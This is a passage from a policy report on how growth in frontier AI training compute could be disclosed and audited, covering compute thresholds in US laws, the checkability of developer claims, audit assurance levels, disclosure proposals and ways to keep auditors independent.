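| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports on training above a threshold, and a figure for large clusters | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Above or below 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
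| New York RAISE Act | Above or below 10²⁶ operations | No | No |

Reporting only whether a model exceeds a compute threshold reveals very little about growth. Suppose a developer trains a model above the European threshold but below the American one, and the next year trains one above both. Its training compute could have grown by 22 per cent, from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 82-fold, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁶.

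### How checkable published claims are

Because the law makes so few figures public, outsiders mostly rely on what developers choose to release. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 documents by 12 developers, and scored each on six points to see whether a reader could check it using only the information released with it. Only 21 per cent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to the conditions in which the developer ran it.

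This is a small proof of concept that uses a scoring system made for the purpose. Even if the claims were a random sample, the true share could be between about 13 and 33 per cent. A claim that nobody can check may still be true.

Compute claims can fail in the same ways. "Ten times the compute of our last model", for instance, is ambiguous without a counting rule.

Often there is no training compute total to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had training compute values for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, and some of those values are its own estimates. Its figure for xAI's Grok 3 from February 2025, the first model it put above 10²⁶ FLOP, was also an estimate. IFP still describes public disclosure about how companies develop AI as minimal in 2026, for both open-weight and closed models.

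Missing figures can distort a trend as well as make it uncertain. If developers stop disclosing the compute of their largest models but keep reporting smaller ones, measured growth in training compute will slow even if actual growth doesn't.

### What an auditor could conclude

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system, while at the higher levels the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company.

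The levels cover safety and security claims in general. The last column of the table applies them to a developer's claim that its training compute grew fourfold in a year.

| Level | Type of audit | What the auditor could conclude about the fourfold claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a system, based largely on company information | The latest total follows from the records the company supplied |
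| AAL-2 | More non-public records, less reliance on company statements, and a view of the whole company | Both years' totals use the same counting rule and agree with chip inventories, bills and the company's allocation of compute |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and processes | The declared runs account for the company's known computing capacity, within a stated error |
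| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can withstand deception | The company hasn't materially misstated a total or hidden a large run |

A growth claim is harder to audit than a single total because it involves at least two models and often two sets of records. An AAL-1 audit of the newest model would leave the base year untested, so AAL-2 is the lowest level that suits growth claims.

Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 is the highest level anyone reaches today. They recommend it for frontier AI generally and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Thorough auditing is difficult even when a company cooperates. For example, METR saw only some of the internal monitoring results when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research.

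They also want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and to withdraw it when those conditions change. For a growth figure, the obvious conditions are the counting rule and the base-year total. If the developer later revises either, the conclusion should lapse until the auditor has checked the revision.

There may soon be many more models to check. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Auditing each company's compute once a year would take less work than auditing every model, and the auditor could still check the totals for a sample of individual models.

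### What the Institute for Progress would have companies publish

IFP wants frontier companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their own research. Its list includes several figures that bear directly on growth:

- how quickly the company's models are improving
- the causes of that improvement, measured in effective compute and split among pre-training, post-training, algorithms, data, distillation and the software around the model
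- how the company divides its actual compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, other research and commercial use
- how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people
- the gap in capability between its internal models and those it has released

The breakdown of actual compute would be the most useful starting point, because a company's scheduling software already records which jobs ran on which chips and an auditor could check the split. Effective compute, by contrast, depends on an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and those estimates differ by several times. Reporting the gap between internal and released models would answer one of the main doubts about Anthropic's trend, which leaves out the company's strongest model.

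IFP's list is long, but it doesn't want the law to require these disclosures. It would limit legal mandates for publication to risk management, and rely on staff and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to restore the older norm of openness. Voluntary disclosure is a weak basis for a growth series, because a company could publish its compute split in a year when the figures look good and stop the next, leaving a gap that is hard to fill later.

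The federal bills it supports deal with risk and incidents. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. Such reports could alert the government to an acceleration, but it would struggle to measure one without a series of figures.

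IFP also proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside the companies. Those staff could see internal models and major research projects without the companies having to publish anything.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it.

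Evaluators who are on site all year could notice what a ten-day review would miss, such as a large training run that never leads to a release. They could verify growth only if their terms gave them access to chip logs and base-year figures as well as the models. They would also need the right to publish disagreements, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether silence meant approval.

Later that month, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

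The accord could get auditors into companies faster than legislation would. Its value for compute reporting would depend on what the auditor has to give an opinion on. An auditor could find a company's internal controls, which are its own procedures, satisfactory without recalculating any totals.

### Keeping auditors independent

An auditor that depends on a company for income or access has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers currently usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

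Under one proposal, auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would face a waiting period. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

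A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Developers would then no longer choose their own auditors, but conflicts of interest could remain. If only a handful of organisations have the expertise, a developer may have hired most of them for other work.

Some of the proposal's contributors also have an interest in its adoption, because they work for METR, Apollo Research or UL Solutions, which test or certify products and could gain work if audits became standard. That is a good reason for someone other than auditors to set the standards, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

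### Whether an audit tests the number

A common objection to audits is that they certify procedure without testing the reported number. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". An auditor of training compute might confirm that the developer has a written counting rule and a manager who signs the total, without finding out whether the total is right.

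Checking a developer's method is more useful for auditing growth than for auditing a single total, because errors that repeat every year cancel out of the growth rate. If a developer always assumes 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure is 32, it overstates its compute by 25 per cent each year but reports the correct growth rate. An auditor who confirms that the developer used the same method in both years has ruled out one common source of false growth.

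The objection holds when the error changes from one year to the next. Suppose utilisation was 40 per cent in the first year and 32 per cent in the second, but the developer entered 40 both times. It would report fourfold growth when the true figure was 3.2-fold, and its procedure would look consistent. The auditor has to measure utilisation from the logs to catch this.

An audit that tests the number would therefore include some recalculation. The auditor could sample jobs from the reported total and look for the matching chip records, which would expose invented or inflated entries. The auditor could also sample jobs from the cluster's own logs and check that the developer counted each one correctly, which would expose omissions. The auditor needs to choose both samples. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria, not just validate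 the company's approach.

The opinion should then include an error range, which a statement that the company followed its procedures does not provide. If the auditor confirms each year's total to within 10 per cent, reported fourfold growth means true growth was between 3.3-fold and 4.9-fold. The European Commission's 30 per cent margin leaves a much wider range.

An auditor with the logs and enough time to recalculate a sample could find most of the ordinary mistakes, convenient assumptions and changes of method that matter. The audit would still depend on the logs being genuine and complete, and finding a hidden cluster would take technical checks on chips and data centres.
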